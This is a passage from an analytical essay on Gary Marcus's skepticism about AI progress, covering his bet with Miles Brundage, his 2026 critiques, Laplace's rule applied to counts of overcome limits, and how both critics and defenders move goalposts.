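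Marcus made a more precise commitment in December 2024, in a bet with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. They listed ten tasks and agreed that Brundage would win if AI could do at least eight by the end of 2027. If Brundage wins, Marcus gives $2,000 to charity. Otherwise, Brundage gives $20,000. At those stakes, the bet was fair to Brundage only if he was at least 91% confident of winning (20,000/22,000).

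Some of the tasks now look easy or at least reachable, such as learning a new video game within hours and translating written proofs into a form a computer can check. AI's mathematical work in 2026 is also a plausible start on another task, making Nobel-worthy discoveries with little human help. But the list also includes writing books good enough for a Pulitzer Prize and screenplays good enough for an Oscar. If AI fails at both, Brundage wins only if it succeeds at every other task. Marcus could therefore win the bet even if AI has become far more capable than he expected.

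In *The great Generative AI unraveling*, published on 13 November, Marcus (2026) repeated his warning, which dated from 2023, that companies using similar methods and data would end up in price wars with little profit. He still thought language models were unreliable and poor at following instructions. He pointed out that Nvidia's shares had fallen by 29% in six months, but admitted that high valuations had lasted much longer than he expected.

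These are mostly claims about business. A company can lose money on technology that works, especially when its competitors have the same technology, so falling share prices are weak evidence about whether current methods have a built-in limit. Only the claims about reliability are directly relevant to that question.

Marcus's emphasis has also shifted from disappointment towards danger. In *The Case for Boycotting Generative AI* (Marcus, 2026), he accused the leading laboratories of doing something irreversible and dangerous without public consent, though he wrote that he was not very worried about extinction. In *Will Generative AI do more harm than good?* (Marcus, 2026), he listed harms including phishing, disinformation and a wave of hacking. These warnings are compatible with his old ones, since unreliable technology can do harm, but several of the harms depend on systems that work quite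 well. As a remedy, he still hopes for new approaches with a closer connection to symbolic AI.

### How the count decides the answer

Estimates of future progress depend heavily on which past cases are counted. After s successes in n trials, Laplace's rule of succession estimates the chance that the next trial succeeds as (s + 1)/(n + 2). If only the three overcome limits among the ten on Marcus's list count as successes, the chance that a similar limit is overcome over a similar period is 4/12, or 33%. If the four reduced limits count too, it is 8/12, or 67%. The five scenes from Alexander's image bet, all of which models eventually drew, give 6/7, or 86%. None of these figures is a serious forecast, because the rule assumes that the cases are alike and independent, which they aren't.

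People also remember cases selectively. A critic's failed prediction makes a good story, but few people outside the field hear that the best result for resisting altered images has not improved in two years. Critics remember Hinton's failed prediction about radiologists better than the forecasts that came true. Either side can also cite machine translation, depending on the date it chooses, because it was a failure in 1966 and a success fifty years later.

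Defenders often accuse critics of moving the goalposts by demanding something harder each time a machine passes a test. This is sometimes fair, as when someone says a task requires real understanding, then drops the task once a machine can do it instead of admitting a mistake. But a test often stands in for a broader ability, and if a model passes a reading test by exploiting shortcuts, it is reasonable to ask for a better test. The successive versions of ARC-AGI can be defended this way. Defenders move the goalposts too, as when companies that had promised a car that could drive anywhere later offered a taxi for mapped cities.

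Both sides also describe the winning method so broadly that almost any success confirms both views. Sutton's "general methods" include search and learning, so his lesson covers both Deep Blue, which relied mainly on search, and language models, which rely mainly on learning. Reinforcement learning, written-out reasoning and code interpreters can all count as further examples of these methods. Marcus can likewise count Lean, ordinary code and even a model's own algebraic notes as symbolic AI.

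Researchers can avoid this by specifying the methods and the date in advance. A defender might predict that by the end of 2028 a transformer trained only by prediction and reward, with no software written specifically for household tasks, will load an unfamiliar dishwasher nine times out of ten. A critic could accept that wording or propose another, and neither could later claim to have meant a different kind of system.
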